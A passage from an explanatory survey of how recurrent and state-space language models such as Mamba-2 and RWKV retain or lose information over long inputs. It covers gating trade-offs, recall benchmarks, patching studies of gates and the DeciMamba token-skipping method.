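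The training data also complicate the interpretation. The training set included only documents of at least 4,000 tokens, which excluded 97.6 per cent of the corpus, and longer sequences were filled by joining documents with a marker. A sequence of 64,000 tokens may therefore contain several unrelated documents, and the model may have learned to clear its state between documents rather than to fade details within one. Within runs of 12 sequences, each sequence after the first started from the state left by the previous one, although the learning signal stopped at the boundary. So the states encountered inputs longer than one sequence in training, but the training length limited how far back the learning signal could reach.

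The original Mamba failed in the same way as Mamba-2. RWKV-5 and RWKV-6 failed less severely, perhaps because their states are smaller.

### When strong gating favours memorising

Tong and colleagues studied the other extreme, where a model's gates start out forgetting quickly. Such a model tends to store facts in its weights instead of learning to read them from its input.

They built a task that a model can attempt either by memorising labels or by reading its input. It has $P$ items, each with a fixed label of +1 or −1. Every example shows some of the items with their labels, each flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, and the model must give the label shown for one of them. A model that has memorised the fixed labels is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and only a model that reads its input can always be right.

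The model is a stripped-down Mamba-2 layer with one head and the same retention factor at every step. Let $\alpha$ be the retained fraction of the relevant item when the question arrives. At the start of training, the two solutions grow at rates with the ratio

$$\frac{\text{growth of reading}}{\text{growth of memorising}} = \frac{P\,\alpha^2}{(1-2\varepsilon)(1+\alpha)^2}$$

Memorising is slower with more items, because only one in every $P$ questions is about a given item. It is also slower when labels flip often, because the updates partly cancel out. Reading depends on $\alpha^2$ because fading weakens the label in the output and the learning signal by the same factor. The LSTM's forget gate similarly affects both remembering and learning to remember.

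Setting the ratio to 1 gives a critical retained fraction, which for many items is approximately

$$\alpha^* \approx \sqrt{\frac{1 - 2\varepsilon}{P}}$$

With 32 items and a tenth of the labels flipped, $\alpha^*$ is about 0.16. A trace falls to this level after about 180 tokens if the retention factor is 0.99, and after 17 if it is 0.9. If the task depends on tokens further back than that, the model begins by memorising.

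The model eventually learns to read, but the delay is roughly proportional to $1/(\alpha_0 \ln(1/\alpha_0))$, where $\alpha_0$ is the initial retained fraction. Reducing $\alpha_0$ from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent makes the delay about 50 times as long. Since $\alpha_0$ shrinks exponentially with distance, the delay grows almost exponentially with distance. The derivation simplifies the training dynamics, but the delays in trained copies of the small model followed the predicted pattern.

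The same effect appeared in a full Mamba-2 model with 24 layers. Its inputs listed up to 512 key–value pairs from a fixed dictionary of 10,000, with eight tokens in each key and each value. Each token of a value had a 10 per cent chance of being changed, so answering from the memorised dictionary was fully correct only 43 per cent of the time. The questions concerned the first tenth of the list, the part furthest from the question. With Mamba-2's ordinary starting gates, the model still relied on memorisation after 100,000 training steps. With weaker gating it learned to read the list, and the training time it needed was roughly proportional to the starting decay rate.

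### When weak gating lets distractors pile up

Weak gating has a cost in long inputs. To isolate it, Tong and colleagues made the labels random, so that memorising was useless, and had the model read one label from a list of $\ell$ items. Each item is a random vector of $d$ numbers. Without any decay, the error rate is about

$$\Phi\left(-\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell - 1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With $d = 128$, the error is 2 per cent for 33 items, 16 per cent for 129 items and 36 per cent for 1,024. It approaches 50 per cent, which is pure guessing, as the list grows.

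Decay limits the number of items that interfere, but it also weakens the one that the question asks about. If the retention factor is $a$, the accuracy for an item $n$ steps back is

$$\Phi\left(a^{n}\sqrt{\frac{d}{\sum_{j \ne n} a^{2j}}}\right)$$

The sum runs over all the other items. Tong and colleagues prove that, when the effective context length $\tau = -1/\ln a$ is much smaller than $d$, the distance to the furthest item the model can recall at a given accuracy is proportional to $\tau \ln(d/\tau)$, however long the input. The table applies the accuracy formula to an endless list with $d = 128$.

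| Effective length τ | Retention factor | Furthest item recalled with 90% accuracy | Accuracy for an item 50 steps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.78 | 7 steps back | 50% |
| 16 | 0.94 | 18 | 57% |
| 64 | 0.984 | 29 | 82% |
| 128 | 0.992 | 13 | 83% |
| 256 | 0.996 | none | 80% |
| 1,024 | 0.999 | none | 68% |

The model forgets too much at the top of the table and too little at the bottom. No constant factor lets this one head recall the item 50 steps back with 90 per cent accuracy. A real model can do better because it has many heads and layers, and gates that respond to the text, but each head faces the same trade-off.

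The 24-layer model benefited from stronger gating when the questions were about the last tenth of the list instead of the first. After training on lists of up to 512 pairs, the models with stronger starting gates did better on lists of up to 2,048. In another artificial task, small Mamba-2 models had to choose a logical rule from a list by its number. After training on lists of up to 8 rules, the strongly gated models remained perfectly accurate on far longer lists, while the weakly gated ones lost accuracy.

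The starting values have such lasting effects because training hardly moves the gates. Before the logical-rule training, the median effective length ranged from 0.2 to 21,000 tokens across seven versions of the model. After 200,000 steps, the versions still ranked in the same order. The longest median had fallen to 12,000 tokens, while another had gone from 297 to 315 and a third from 17 to 14. In the simplified model, the gate's rate of change contains the factor $(\alpha \ln \alpha)^2$. This is 0.12 when half the trace is left, but only about 0.0001 when 99 per cent is left and 0.00005 when 0.1 per cent is left. A gate that starts near either extreme therefore changes very slowly.

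### Choosing a tool from a list

Tong and colleagues also tested gating on a practical task. A language model acting as an agent often receives a list of functions, or tools, and has to call the right one. A model that has not processed the list properly may call a tool that does not exist.

They trained Mamba-2 models with 1.5 billion parameters and a transformer with 2 billion on 300 billion tokens of text, in sequences of about 4,000 tokens. They then multiplied the decay rates of each Mamba-2 model by a constant, which strengthened or weakened its gates without erasing anything else it had learned. Next, they fine-tuned all the models on tool calling with lists of up to 24 tools. They tested the models on a version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark for tool use, with longer lists of tools. A search program put the most relevant tool first, and therefore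 furthest from the answer.

Models with weaker gating generally scored moderately higher. They also hallucinated less often, making fewer well-formed calls to tools that were not on the list. Some did better than the model that kept the gates it had learned from ordinary text, so the learned gates forgot too quickly for this task.

Weaker gating did not hurt performance here, contrary to expectation. All the Mamba-2 models handled lists longer than those in training about equally well, and better than the transformer, which did well only up to the lengths it was trained on. Weaker gating did hurt performance when the search program was unreliable and could leave out the right tool or put it anywhere in the list. Longer lists then helped because they were more likely to include the right tool, and models with moderate gating used them best.

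### Decay in a looped transformer

Another experiment tested forgetting across repeated computation instead of across text. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly and carries a state from one application to the next. Kavuncu and Hafez (2026), in *LSTM-UT*, trained such models on Rule 30, a simple program that updates a row of 64 zeros and ones step by step. Each digit's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours, and small differences in the starting row soon lead to very different results. The models had to perform one update with each application of the block.

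The models trained on 1 to 12 updates and then had to continue to 60. In the plain version, the block adds its output to the state and nothing fades. A second version multiplies the old state by 0.9 first:

$$x_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,x + \Delta(x)$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the change that the block computes and is unrelated to Mamba's Δ. In a separate test, the model had to output an earlier row after up to 20 updates. The table shows the percentage of rows with all 64 cells correct.

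| Design | Correct after 60 updates | Earlier rows recalled |
|---|---|---|
| No decay | 0% | 54% |
| Fixed factor of 0.9 | 99.6% | 54% |
| Fixed factor of 0.5 | 99.98% | 45% |
| Input-dependent gate on the update, no decay | 0% | 70% |
| The same gate and a fixed factor of 0.9 | 41% | 53% |
| Separate LSTM-style cell (LSTM-UT) | 99.7% | 68% |
| The same cell without its forget gate | 43% | not tested |

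A fixed decay factor of 0.9 was enough to restore the computation beyond the training range, without adding parameters. Without decay, the plain models broke down after 18 to 31 updates because small errors did not shrink faster than new ones accumulated. When Kavuncu and Hafez introduced a small error, it halved within 6 updates in the models with a factor of 0.9, but took 39 updates to halve in those without decay. In both cases where the average was near 40 per cent, two of the five training runs succeeded and three failed.

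Fixed decay did not improve recall. An input-dependent gate did, because it could protect some parts of the state while others changed, but it did not stabilise the computation. Only the LSTM-style cell, whose forget gate makes the decay itself depend on the input, ranked near the top on both recall and stability. These results come from one small artificial task with three to five runs per design. They concern errors in the model's own computation, whereas in Mamba-2 the disturbance comes from other tokens, though decay reduces both.

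### Why both complaints can be true

The finding that recurrent models forget too much applies within the training length, and the finding that they forget too little applies beyond it. Within the training length, keeping everything causes little error, only 2 per cent for 33 items, while fading hides early facts and slows down learning to read them. Beyond the training length, the same weak decay fills the state until even recent tokens become unreadable. Tong and colleagues observed the first problem in models that had to look back to the start of a sequence of familiar length, and Chen and colleagues observed the second in models running past 8,000 tokens.

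Both can also be true of a single model. Its heads forget at different speeds, so a fact may fade from the fast heads while the slow ones hold too much other information for the model to recover it from them. The total amount of forgetting is then a poor predictor of whether the model can recall a given fact.

Chen and colleagues inferred from passkey tests that training makes a model retain more and more, while Tong and colleagues found that gates stay close to where they started. The first result comes from a large model reading ordinary text and the second from a four-layer model on an artificial task. Only Tong and colleagues tracked the gates during training, so the passkey result could also reflect changes in what the model writes to its state. Tracking the gates of a large model throughout ordinary training would settle the disagreement.

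The delta rule can also keep a state from overcrowding without decay, by removing old values. Another approach is to control retention and writing with separate gates, as the LSTM does. With a tied gate like the GRU's, a channel that keeps 99.9 per cent of its old state can write new material at no more than 0.1 per cent of full strength. *Naju* (Lim and Yoon, 2026) therefore uses separate gates in a state-space model.

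Small models were tested at 2,048 tokens, four times the training length, on one task that requires holding stored values and another that requires replacing them. Naju was 99 per cent accurate at holding values and 89 per cent at replacing them, compared with 62 and 77 per cent for Mamba. Gated linear attention, a close relative of Mamba-2, scored 88 per cent at replacing values but only 7 per cent at holding them. The xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, held values perfectly but replaced them correctly only 73 per cent of the time. Like Naju, the xLSTM has separate forget and input gates, so separating them cannot fully explain Naju's result.

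## Recall tests on finished models

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, measured how far back a trained LSTM language model uses its input. They cut, shuffled or replaced the earlier words in newspaper and Wikipedia articles and recorded how much worse the model then predicted the next word.

The LSTM's perplexity was within about 1 per cent of its value with the whole history when the model saw only the latest 150 tokens of a newspaper article, or 250 of a Wikipedia article. Changing the model's size, or how far back gradients were propagated in training, altered the perplexity but not the number of tokens needed. But that number varied with the word being predicted, from the last 10 tokens for a determiner such as "the" to about 50 for frequent words and more than 200 for rare words.

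Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back made no difference, but replacing it with random text did. The state therefore recorded roughly which words had occurred but not their order, as one might expect of a running sum whose old terms all have similar weights.

Khandelwal and colleagues then deleted earlier occurrences of the word the model was about to predict. This raised perplexity by almost 9 per cent if the word had occurred in the last 50 tokens. If it had occurred only further back, the deletion raised perplexity by 2 per cent, while removing all the distant text raised it by 12 per cent. The LSTM copied recent words and guessed distant ones from the general topic. A neural cache, which stores the network's past outputs and looks up similar ones, partly made up for this. Without it, perplexity on words that had occurred only further back was 28 per cent higher for newspaper articles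 and 53 per cent higher for Wikipedia.

These figures overstate the model's dependence on context, because it was never trained on damaged text. When Khandelwal and colleagues cut its input to 13 tokens, perplexity rose by 25 per cent. The increase was only about 8 per cent for an LSTM that other researchers had trained on 13-token contexts.

### What each test measures

Researchers now mostly plant a specific item in the input and ask for it back.

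| Test | The model's task | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Return a few digits hidden in repetitive filler | Whether the model can hold many facts at once |
| Needle in a haystack | Return a fact planted in unrelated prose | Whether it can find a fact worded differently from the question |
| Phonebook | Return the number listed for one name among many | How it handles ordinary prose, much of which is predictable |
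| Key–value recall | Return values from a random list, after training on such lists | What the same design learns from ordinary text |
| Copying | Repeat the input token by token, at increasing lengths | Whether it can pick out one item on request |
| RULER | Complete 13 tasks, mostly retrieval | Whether it can work out an answer that the text does not contain |

These tests differ greatly in how much a model has to store. A five-digit passkey contains 17 bits, and its repetitive filler adds almost nothing. In the phonebook that Yarden and colleagues use, each number has ten random digits, or 33 bits. If the question comes after the list, the model has to store every number, so 100 entries hold 200 times as much information as the passkey, not counting the names. A recurrent model can therefore find a passkey in 100,000 tokens and still fail on a one-page phonebook.

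*RULER* (2024) combines eight versions of the needle test with variable tracking, two tasks that involve extracting recurring words, and two kinds of question answering. Its first round covered 17 models at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Almost all did worse on the other tasks as the text grew, despite perfect scores on the standard needle test.

### Phonebooks and key–value lists

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compared a transformer, a Mamba model and a Mamba-2 model on the phonebook test. Each had about 8 billion parameters and was trained on the same 1.1 trillion tokens, in sequences of 4,096. When the question followed the list, the transformer was almost always right for lists up to the 4,096-token training length, while both Mamba models began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens.

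A lack of room in the state does not explain this failure, because Mamba-2's state contains about 59 million numbers, more than 100,000 for each token of a 500-token list. Mamba-2 still failed the phonebook test in the same way after training on 3.5 trillion tokens, although the extra training had cut its deficit on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 17 points to 1.4.

The wrong answers usually had several of the right number's digits in the right places, a pattern Waleffe and colleagues call fuzzy memory. If the entry had faded completely, digits would have matched only by chance. The model still held an imprecise trace of the entry, which suggests interference more than decay.

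Waleffe and colleagues also gave the wanted name before the list, so that the model could ignore every other entry. The Mamba models did better but still lost accuracy well before 4,096 tokens. Yarden and colleagues trace this failure to gates that receive the name too late, since adding the word "target" to the right entry helps substantially.

Recurrent designs do much better when they train directly on recall. Peng, Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer RWKV-7 models on lists of key–value pairs. With a state of 8,192 numbers, the model recalled 73 per cent of the values from 256 pairs, and with twice the state it recalled 95 per cent. By their count, the smaller state stored about half a bit per number. The interference formula of Koren and colleagues, described earlier, gives about 70 per cent for one matrix of 8,192 numbers and 4,096 possible values. The agreement is partly luck, because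 RWKV-7 divides its state between two layers and also removes old values, but it suggests that interference limits recall here too.

On another set of artificial tasks, a small RWKV-7 model recalled every value from a noisy list, while a transformer recalled 87 per cent. The phonebook gap is therefore specific to models trained on ordinary text, where copying long random lists exactly is rarely useful.

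For the passkey test, Peng, Zhang and colleagues used RWKV-7 models trained on ordinary text in sequences of about 4,000 tokens. They then trained the models further on sequences of 128,000 tokens and repeated the test.

| Model | Reliable range before | Reliable range after | Clear decline after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 19,600 tokens | 29,000 tokens | around 40,000 |
| 2.9 billion parameters | 35,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens | around 50,000 |

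Before the extra training, one model's range was already about five times its original training length, and the other's was about nine times. Afterwards, the larger model's range of perfect recall was slightly shorter, but its accuracy declined later. Neither model came close to 128,000 tokens, so training length was not the only limit.

Passkey scores are also a poor guide to how well a model predicts a long text. When RWKV-7 models trained on the larger corpus read whole books, their prediction error began to rise after about 10,000 tokens. RWKV-7 models trained on a smaller corpus, with the same sequence length of about 4,000 tokens, showed no such rise. Peng, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the larger models and corpus led to overfitting to particular lengths, and they found that training on longer sequences restored the models' ability to predict long texts.

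### Which tokens Mamba loses

All these tests cue the model, directly or through its training, to remember something. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (December 2025) removes that cue. As described earlier, it uses a second network to reconstruct the input from Mamba's state. This gives a copying curve for ordinary text of up to 256 tokens.

For a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, the overlap between the original text and its reconstruction, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 98.6 for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 and 66.6 for 256. Larger models generally did better, especially on longer texts. The kind of text affected the overlap as much as its length did.

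| Text, 256 tokens long | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 69.7 |
| Tweets in Standard American English | 65.3 |
| The same tweets in African American Vernacular English | 59.7 |
| Mathematics problems | 41.6 |
| Random number tokens | 0.5 |

In news text, the smallest model's reconstructions left out 51 per cent of numbers and 36 per cent of the words in names of organisations. The model with 1.4 billion parameters left out 23 and 12 per cent. When a reconstructed number was wrong, most of its digits were usually wrong. In one case "42" became "57". These are separate tokens, so an imprecise record of one need not produce a number of similar size.

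The likely reason is that individual numbers are rare in the training data. In a sample of that data, each distinct number token appeared 14 times on average, and each distinct determiner about 16,000 times. A model can fill in a missing "the" from the surrounding words but cannot fill in a missing price. Reconstructions also left out more of the texts that Mamba predicted badly. In a third experiment, each input was a single token repeated. The reconstruction contained the right token more than 90 per cent of the time but the right number of repetitions only when there were four.

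Some of the errors may come from the second network rather than the state. The paper is also inconsistent about the effect of position. According to its text, the earliest tokens are lost up to six times as often as the latest, but the caption of the matching graph reports more errors at later positions. This inconsistency does not affect the results on kinds of token.

### Fading with distance and collapse past the training length

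*Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) compares gradual fading with collapse past the training length in three models of about 3 billion parameters each. One is built on attention, one on Mamba-2, and one combines the two.

These models generate text by diffusion. They start from blanks and fill in several tokens at each pass, whereas an ordinary language model writes one token at a time. They complete a block of 32 tokens before starting the next. Finished blocks no longer change, so the attention model can keep a KV cache for them and the Mamba model can keep a state. All three models were trained on 300 billion tokens, in sequences of only 1,024.

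In the needle test, the researchers hid a short key in a longer text. The table gives average recall.

| Length of text | Attention | Hybrid | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 12% | 53% | 76% |
| 4,000 | 2% | 38% | 32% |
| 8,000 | 0% | 23% | 24% |
| 16,000 | 0% | 2% | 22% |

Averaged over five positions of the key, the Mamba model kept some recall at 16 times its training length, but the results look different when split by position.

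| Position of the key | Attention, 2,000 tokens | Mamba, 2,000 tokens | Attention, 4,000 tokens | Mamba, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the text | 1% | 26% | 0% | 6% |
| One quarter in | 1% | 67% | 0% | 4% |
| Middle | 1% | 86% | 0% | 5% |
| Three quarters in | 5% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| End, next to the question | 53% | 99% | 9% | 98% |

Mamba's recall fades with distance. At 16,000 tokens it still found 99 per cent of the keys next to the question, but that position alone contributes about 20 points to the average of 22, so it found almost nothing further back. Recall at the same distance also fell in the longer text. Mamba found a key about 1,000 tokens back 86 per cent of the time in the shorter text and 49 per cent in the longer one, which suggests that the additional older material interferes. The attention model failed differently, missing most of the keys even right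 beside the question at 4,000 tokens.

Mamba held steady only on LongBench, a set of 16 more realistic tasks. Its score went from 11.2 at 2,000 tokens to 10.2 at 16,000, while the attention model's fell from 7.1 to 3.6. All of these scores are low, so Mamba's stability mostly means that a small model trained on short texts stayed about equally poor at these tasks.

*Fixed State, Long Reach* attributes the difference to position encoding. The attention layers use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Distances beyond 1,024 tokens never occurred in training. The Mamba state contains no explicit positions, so a longer text only requires more updates.

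This account can explain why even the nearest key was lost. The distance between that key and the question was within the training range, but thousands of older tokens at distances outside that range were competing with it for attention weight. The researchers tested a standard remedy, NTK-RoPE, which slows the rotation so that positions in a long text move closer to the training range. It did not change the attention model's needle scores at any length, and it raised that model's LongBench score at 16,000 tokens only from 3.6 to 4.8. For the hybrid, it raised needle recall at 16,000 tokens from 2 to 14 per cent but lowered the LongBench score.

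Position encoding may therefore be only part of the cause, or this remedy may be too weak. Testing an attention model without rotary encoding, such as the Forgetting Transformer with its gates alone, would help to separate these explanations, but the experiment did not include one. It also did not include a model trained on longer sequences, although *Fixed State, Long Reach* calls such training an obvious way to improve the scores. The results therefore concern extrapolation beyond the training length, and do not show that Mamba has better recall than a transformer within a length that both have trained on, where Waleffe and colleagues found the reverse.

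### Text lost inside the window

A transformer can also fail to use text that it still stores exactly. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) reported that language models answered questions best when the relevant passage was near the start or end of the input, and worst when it was in the middle. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses between given options, on texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. All three also did worst when the supporting sentence was near the middle, where Jev's accuracy fell to 80 per cent.

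By contrast, Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) found no notable difference between the 11 positions where it placed a needle. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and kept the task the same while increasing the amount of surrounding text. Chroma sells search software for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs work badly, but it published its code.

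The models got worse as the input grew longer in every experiment, and they declined faster when the question and the needle shared less wording. The standard needle test does not show this faster decline because its question repeats the needle's words. In a harder example, which Chroma takes from the NoLiMa benchmark, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the text mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum.

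Chroma also added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but do not answer the question. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, a distractor gave the best writing advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The models also did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, though Chroma doesn't explain why.

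Its test on chat histories gives the clearest evidence that the loss comes from failing to select the relevant text. The models answered 306 questions, each once with a full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did much better with the short version. Claude Sonnet 4 once replied that the history gave no dates for two events, although it did. Letting the models reason before answering raised the scores on both versions but did not close the gap.

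*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tests the effects of length and content separately in five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. With neutral filler, accuracy stayed between 97 and 100 per cent on four of the models at up to 4,000 tokens, and on one of those four, Qwen2.5-1.5B, at up to 32,000. When the researchers filled the same positions with statements worded like the evidence, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 per cent at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The loss of accuracy tracked the evidence's share of attention more closely than the number of tokens.

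The softmax explains this. In the earlier example, a token with a score of 10 received 96 per cent of the weight against 1,000 tokens with a score of 0. Ten times as much filler would lower its weight to 69 per cent, but adding 20 look-alikes with a score of 9.5 to the original filler would lower it to 8 per cent. This resembles interference in a recurrent state, except that shortening the input can make the fact retrievable again.

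### Long inputs in 2026 models

Large commercial models have since come close to solving plain recall. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two other commercial models scored near the maximum on the recall tasks, which came from RULER and a similar suite. The strongest open models scored above 90 per cent on recall at 128,000 tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since.

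LEAPS measures two abilities other than recall. State tracking requires working out the result of a long series of changes, such as edits to a piece of code. Pattern learning requires inferring a tendency, such as a chess player's style, from many examples. Scores on both fell far more with length than recall scores did, by as much as 80 per cent between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens for some models. State tracking scores declined smoothly, while pattern learning scores sometimes rose at first, as expected with more examples, and then declined.

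One of the state-tracking tasks is the cups game from the section on proofs, enlarged to 100 tables with five cups and three balls on each. Playing it perfectly requires remembering only about 600 bits, however many swaps the text describes. Even so, the commercial models often did no better than a simple guess at 512,000 tokens. Yen and colleagues had instructed them not to solve the task by writing code.

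Many of the reasoning models instead worked through the swaps one by one in writing. Qwen3.5 was listing swap 817 when it reached its output limit. Doubling the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens brought no further gain. This fits the proof that a transformer of fixed depth needs written steps to follow an arbitrarily long series of updates, because the number of steps grows with the text while the output limit stays fixed. The models still had every swap in their context window but failed to compute the current state from them.

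Harder retrieval produces a similar drop. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models, mostly on inputs of 128,000 tokens. Some of the models did well on the basic version, but all of them scored much lower as the researchers made the task harder at the same length.

Length also changes how a model behaves in long web searches. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four flagship models on three benchmarks. As text accumulated, the models gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers long before the context window was full. They also compared seven ways of managing the context. By their analysis, these methods help because a smaller context keeps the model searching when it would otherwise have stopped. A higher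 score after such trimming is therefore weak evidence that the model remembers more of what it read.

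## Editing gates and states inside finished models

When a recurrent model returns the wrong phone number, its recall score does not show why. The gates may have written the number too weakly, it may have faded as the model read later tokens, other entries may have interfered with it, or the model may have stored it well and failed to read it. To separate these possibilities, researchers change one internal quantity in a running model, keep the weights and the text the same, and check whether recall changes. If changing only the gates produces the right number, the state had room for it.

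A common intervention is patching, in which researchers run the model on two nearly identical prompts, one it handles well and one it handles badly, and copy an internal value from one run into the other.

### A phonebook with the question first

Yarden and colleagues used patching to study the mistakes Mamba models make on phonebooks even when the wanted name comes before the list. In that case the state has to hold only one phone number, so limited state capacity cannot easily explain the mistakes.

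Their prompt describes the task, shows two example entries, twice names the person to look up, lists the phonebook and then asks for that person's number. A second version puts the word "target" in front of the correct entry, which adds at most two tokens. They tested two Mamba-2 models: an 8-billion-parameter model that Waleffe and colleagues trained on general text, and Codestral-Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter model that Mistral AI tuned for writing code. The lists had up to 200 entries for the general model and up to 500 for Codestral-Mamba, which was more accurate.

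On long lists, the flag more than doubled the general model's accuracy and also improved Codestral-Mamba's. Accuracy still fell as the lists grew, but much less steeply than without the flag.

Yarden and colleagues then tested whether the state lacked the answer or the model failed to read it. They replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to name the target's profession from each layer's state. With the flag, the probe succeeded more often and from earlier layers onwards, so the flag had improved what the model stored. The selection gates' values for the target's digits and for other people's digits also diverged in earlier layers, and by more, with the flag.

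These results are only correlations, so the researchers ran the prompt without the flag and replaced the gate values at the target's ten digits with those from the flagged run. Accuracy rose almost to the flagged level. The reverse patch lowered accuracy on the flagged prompt to the unflagged level. The patch covered only ten tokens of a long list, but it replaced the gate values for every head in every layer, about 72,000 values in the general model.

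Multiplying the model's own gate values at those ten digits by a constant had an even larger effect. Large factors made accuracy nearly perfect, and small ones brought it close to zero. A larger gate writes a digit more strongly but also weakens the traces of earlier digits. If each digit multiplies a head's old state by $e^{-0.01}$, 91 per cent of the first digit's trace remains after the other nine. With gates ten times as large, the model writes the first digit ten times as strongly and keeps 41 per cent of it, so the trace ends up about 4.4 times as strong as before. With gates a hundred times as large, only 0.01 per cent remains and the first digit is lost. Scaling can't serve as a repair because the experimenter has to know which entry is the right one.

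### Relevance reaches the gates too late

A Mamba-2 layer computes its gates only from its own input, so the gates cannot favour the target's digits until lower layers have marked those digits as relevant. Yarden and colleagues measured how long this takes by training probes to distinguish the last digit of the target entry from the last digits of the others.

With the flag, probes given the token vectors could tell them apart after one or two layers. Without it, their accuracy levelled off only after nearly ten layers. Probes given only the gate values needed several more layers in both cases.

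The researchers then patched the gates of layer 1, then of layers 1 and 2, and so on through the model. The gains accumulated in the early and middle layers, including some where the token vectors already carried the relevance signal but the gates did not yet reflect it. Patching the whole token vector, which corrects everything the layer writes and reads, produced much the same curve as patching the gates, so the gates were the main fault in these layers. The gates distinguish the target entry only after several layers that should have stored it have processed it as an ordinary one.

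Yarden and colleagues do not determine whether training or design causes the delay. Models may rarely need to carry an instruction across hundreds of tokens to predict ordinary text, or a gate that depends on a single token's vector may be too limited. Training the same design on question-first lists would help distinguish these explanations.

Relevance is also unusually clear-cut in the phonebook test, because every entry has the same format and exactly one matters. In a novel or a contract, passages can be partly relevant, and some may become relevant only because of something later. The experiments covered only Mamba-2, because the available Mamba-3 models are too small to do the task reliably.

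### Heads that matter and gates that do not

The patching result does not mean that every gate with a striking pattern controls recall. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) studied heads in Mamba-2 whose gates react strongly to the marker at the start of a text. In a model with 2.7 billion parameters, 254 heads did this, about 5 per cent of the total. With the output of these heads silenced, the model went from finding a planted fact in 30 of 30 trials to finding it in none, in texts of only 1,024 tokens. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen heads did no harm.

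Changing the gates of the same heads had almost no effect on the model's predictions near the start of a text and at line breaks. It reduced the probability of the correct token by a factor of at most 1.2 on average, while silencing the heads' output reduced it by a factor of between 4 and 1,500 across two models. A second set of heads, which shared only 13 members with the first, mattered at least as much. A strong gate reading can therefore identify an important group of heads even if the gates aren't what makes them important, and other groups can be important too.

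The two studies are compatible. Yarden and colleagues changed the gates of all heads at the tokens that held the answer and measured recall, while Jiang and Zhang changed 5% of the heads and measured next-token prediction.

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, traced a recall failure to a single layer by swapping parts between models. They trained Mamba-2 layers one by one to imitate the layers of the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, then assembled them into a complete model. This model scored 64 per cent on tests of general knowledge, close to the transformer's 69. On MMLU, which requires the model to reply with the letter of the right option, it scored 33 per cent, compared with 67 for the transformer and 25 for guessing.

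They then put the original attention layers back, one at a time. Most swaps made little difference or did harm, but restoring layer 17 alone raised the MMLU score to 50 per cent, and two heads in that layer accounted for the whole gain. In the transformer, these heads put most of their weight on the end of the correct option, while the corresponding heads in Mamba-2 spread theirs over neighbouring tokens. The swap cannot show whether sharper selection or larger memory caused the gain, because an attention layer brings both.

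### Dropping the tokens that the gate ignores

*DeciMamba* (Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2024) uses the selection gate to decide which tokens a finished model should skip. The method starts from the sum of Δ over a text, which determines how much of an early token's trace is left. In a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, trained on 2,000-token sequences, this sum was large from the start in most layers and grew in proportion to the length of the text. In layers 16 and 17, which use information from furthest back, it started small but grew exponentially. These two layers matter most for long memory, and they therefore forget faster and faster past the training length.

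Skipping tokens keeps the sum down. The method works as follows:

1. It selects the layers that look furthest back.
2. In each of these layers, it averages Δ over the channels to get a score for every token of the prompt.
3. It keeps the highest-scoring tokens, fewer in each deeper layer, and runs the state update on those alone.

Skipping a token leaves the state unchanged, while processing it with a small Δ still decays the state slightly. These decays accumulate over long runs. At a decay rate of 1, 16,000 tokens with $\Delta = 0.001$ reduce an older trace to about a ten-millionth of its original size.

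Ben-Kish and colleagues trained the small model, with and without the method, to pick which of 11 documents (about 2,000 tokens in total) matches a question. They then tested both versions on more documents.

| Documents | Mamba | With DeciMamba |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.3% | 67.7% |
| 20 | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| 60 | 45.3% | 65.3% |
| 100 | 5.7% | 37.0% |
| 160 | 0.3% | 5.3% |

In a passkey test, again after training on 2,000-token texts, the method extended the model's range from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. Without further training, it also raised most LongBench scores for a larger model with 2.8 billion parameters, for example from 3.9 to 12.6 on trivia questions. However, scores on two summary tasks fell, and the scores stayed low.

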